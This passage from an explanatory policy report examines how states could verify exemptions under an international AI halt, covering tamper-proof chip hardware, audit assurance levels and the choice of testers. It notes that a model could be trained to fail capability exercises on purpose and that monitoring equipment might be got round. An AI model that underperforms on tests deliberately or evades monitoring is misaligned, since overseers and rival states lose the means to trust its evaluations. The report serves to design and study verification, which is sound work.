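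In the equipment-based layers, the models, data and code should stay hidden from the other state. For example, a cable device might record a great deal about the protein model, but a computer that both sides had checked would analyse the recording and report only whether it matched the declaration. According to the paper, states could probably get round the equipment until research has made substantial progress.

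These layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The drug company's original run, which might occupy 1,000 H100s for about three months, is near the lower end of that range. Fine-tuning the finished model with 10^22 FLOP would take the same chips about eight hours, so a system designed for large projects could easily miss it. An engineer who objected to the fine-tuning might be more likely than such a system to expose it.

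Even perfect equipment would only establish which model, data and code the company had used, so that someone could run the right tests on them. It would not show whether the model is narrow. The paper acknowledges that verifying that a score is below some limit is a separate task from determining whether that limit addresses the actual danger.

### A chip that reports only the score

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using trusted hardware to check claims about AI computing. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. The second processor could check a claim across many chips and sign a short statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its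 secret keys and, optionally, disable the chip. The design would be open source so that every state could examine it.

The same hardware could run a test and report the score without disclosing the model. It could also test the model regularly during training and stop the run if a score passed an agreed limit. That would make it possible to grant the drug company an exemption before there is a model to test. The hardware could give each checkpoint a set of programming exercises, and training would continue only while the scores stayed low.

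A company that trained its model to fail the exercises would pass every time. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They think the hardware might be able to verify that no such training took place, but that doing so without revealing private details would be hard. In principle, the processor could also fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it. If each test used 0.4% of the original run's computing, ten tests would add 4%. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that anyone could list all the worrying abilities in advance.

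The hardware may be more useful after the test. It could encrypt the protein model's weights so that only approved devices could run them, and those devices could block further training. The company then couldn't copy the certified model to an ordinary machine and train it to program there. None of the other designs offers such direct control over a model after the inspectors leave.

That control could also be abused. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processors might require a software update about every three months and block any chip that missed one. Whoever controlled the updates could shut down a rival's data centres during a dispute. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution with equipment that both checks and enforces the rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

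### How much deception an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper describes the first level as the best of current practice. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At the highest level, they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

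A certificate meant to convince a rival state would need that highest level, because the applicant has much to gain from deceiving the tester. At a lower level, the tester could conclude that the protein model is narrow only by assuming that the company's records are genuine. A domestic regulator might accept this and rely on the threat of prosecution for fraud. The United States could prosecute a Chinese laboratory less easily, and the Chinese government might have helped with any deception.

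In January 2026, the authors judged that the two highest levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They want companies and governments to fund the missing research and run trials, starting with the third level. The verification studies help explain the difficulty. A tester who wants to rule out deception has to trust the hardware, match the records to the model and account for all the company's other computing.

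The paper also warns that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings expire automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds. For the protein model, those assumptions would include that its weights and its limit on prompt length have not changed.

### Who would do the testing

The designs give the work to different people, or to no person at all:

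| Design | Who tests | What leaves their hands |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's web version | Agency officials | At most a summary for other states, except in an emergency or after a violation |
| Scher and colleagues' version | American and Chinese inspectors approve runs; officials of the technical body test models | Information relevant to compliance, for the US and China |
| Trusted data centre | Approved software, or inspectors inside | A short answer |
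| Petrie and colleagues' hardware | A processor sealed in with the chip | A signed score or statement |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Independent private auditors | A report, with a redacted version for outsiders |

A rival state would most readily believe its own testers, but the host would be most reluctant to accept them because they could memorise what they see. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period before auditors move into the AI industry. A treaty could impose one on inspectors too, although the host would have no good way to check whether they were secretly advising their own country's laboratories.

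If an international agency does the inspecting, each state gets less direct access to the other's secrets. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. But an agency's staff are still citizens of some country, and a government could recruit one of them as a spy. The agency would also need people skilled at drawing out a model's abilities, and many of them work for the companies it would inspect. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A halt could make hiring easier, because it would leave some of these people without jobs.

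A neutral third party would suit both sides if they could find one. Petrie and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust, and offer their hardware as a substitute. Private auditors have more experience with AI companies, but their clients might choose the most lenient firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contracts to prevent this, and a government-backed supervisory body to check the auditors' work. Washington and Beijing would both have to back that body for both to accept a certificate.

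A state could refuse to show its code to any of these testers. If a state refuses to show data, *Article IV* lets the agency turn down the training run without proving that the state has cheated. The same rule would work for exemptions. It would not help much if both powers refused, because then neither could certify anything and they might abandon the limits instead.

Petrie and colleagues also warn that extensive transparency could speed up the transfer of technology between rivals and make their race worse. During a halt, a stolen training method would be less useful, since nobody could legally use it to train a large general model. It would become useful again if the agreement collapsed, so a state that expected a collapse would have a strong reason to collect such methods while its inspectors still had access.

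Developers could also learn from the testers. If testers found a better way to bring out a model's programming ability by fine-tuning, the company could use it to improve the model. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would restrict research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose systems, and some work on better tests might fall under that rule. The testers might then need permission to do the research and would have to keep the results secret from the companies they inspect. Prompting methods pose less of a legal problem, because the draft's definition of training methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights.
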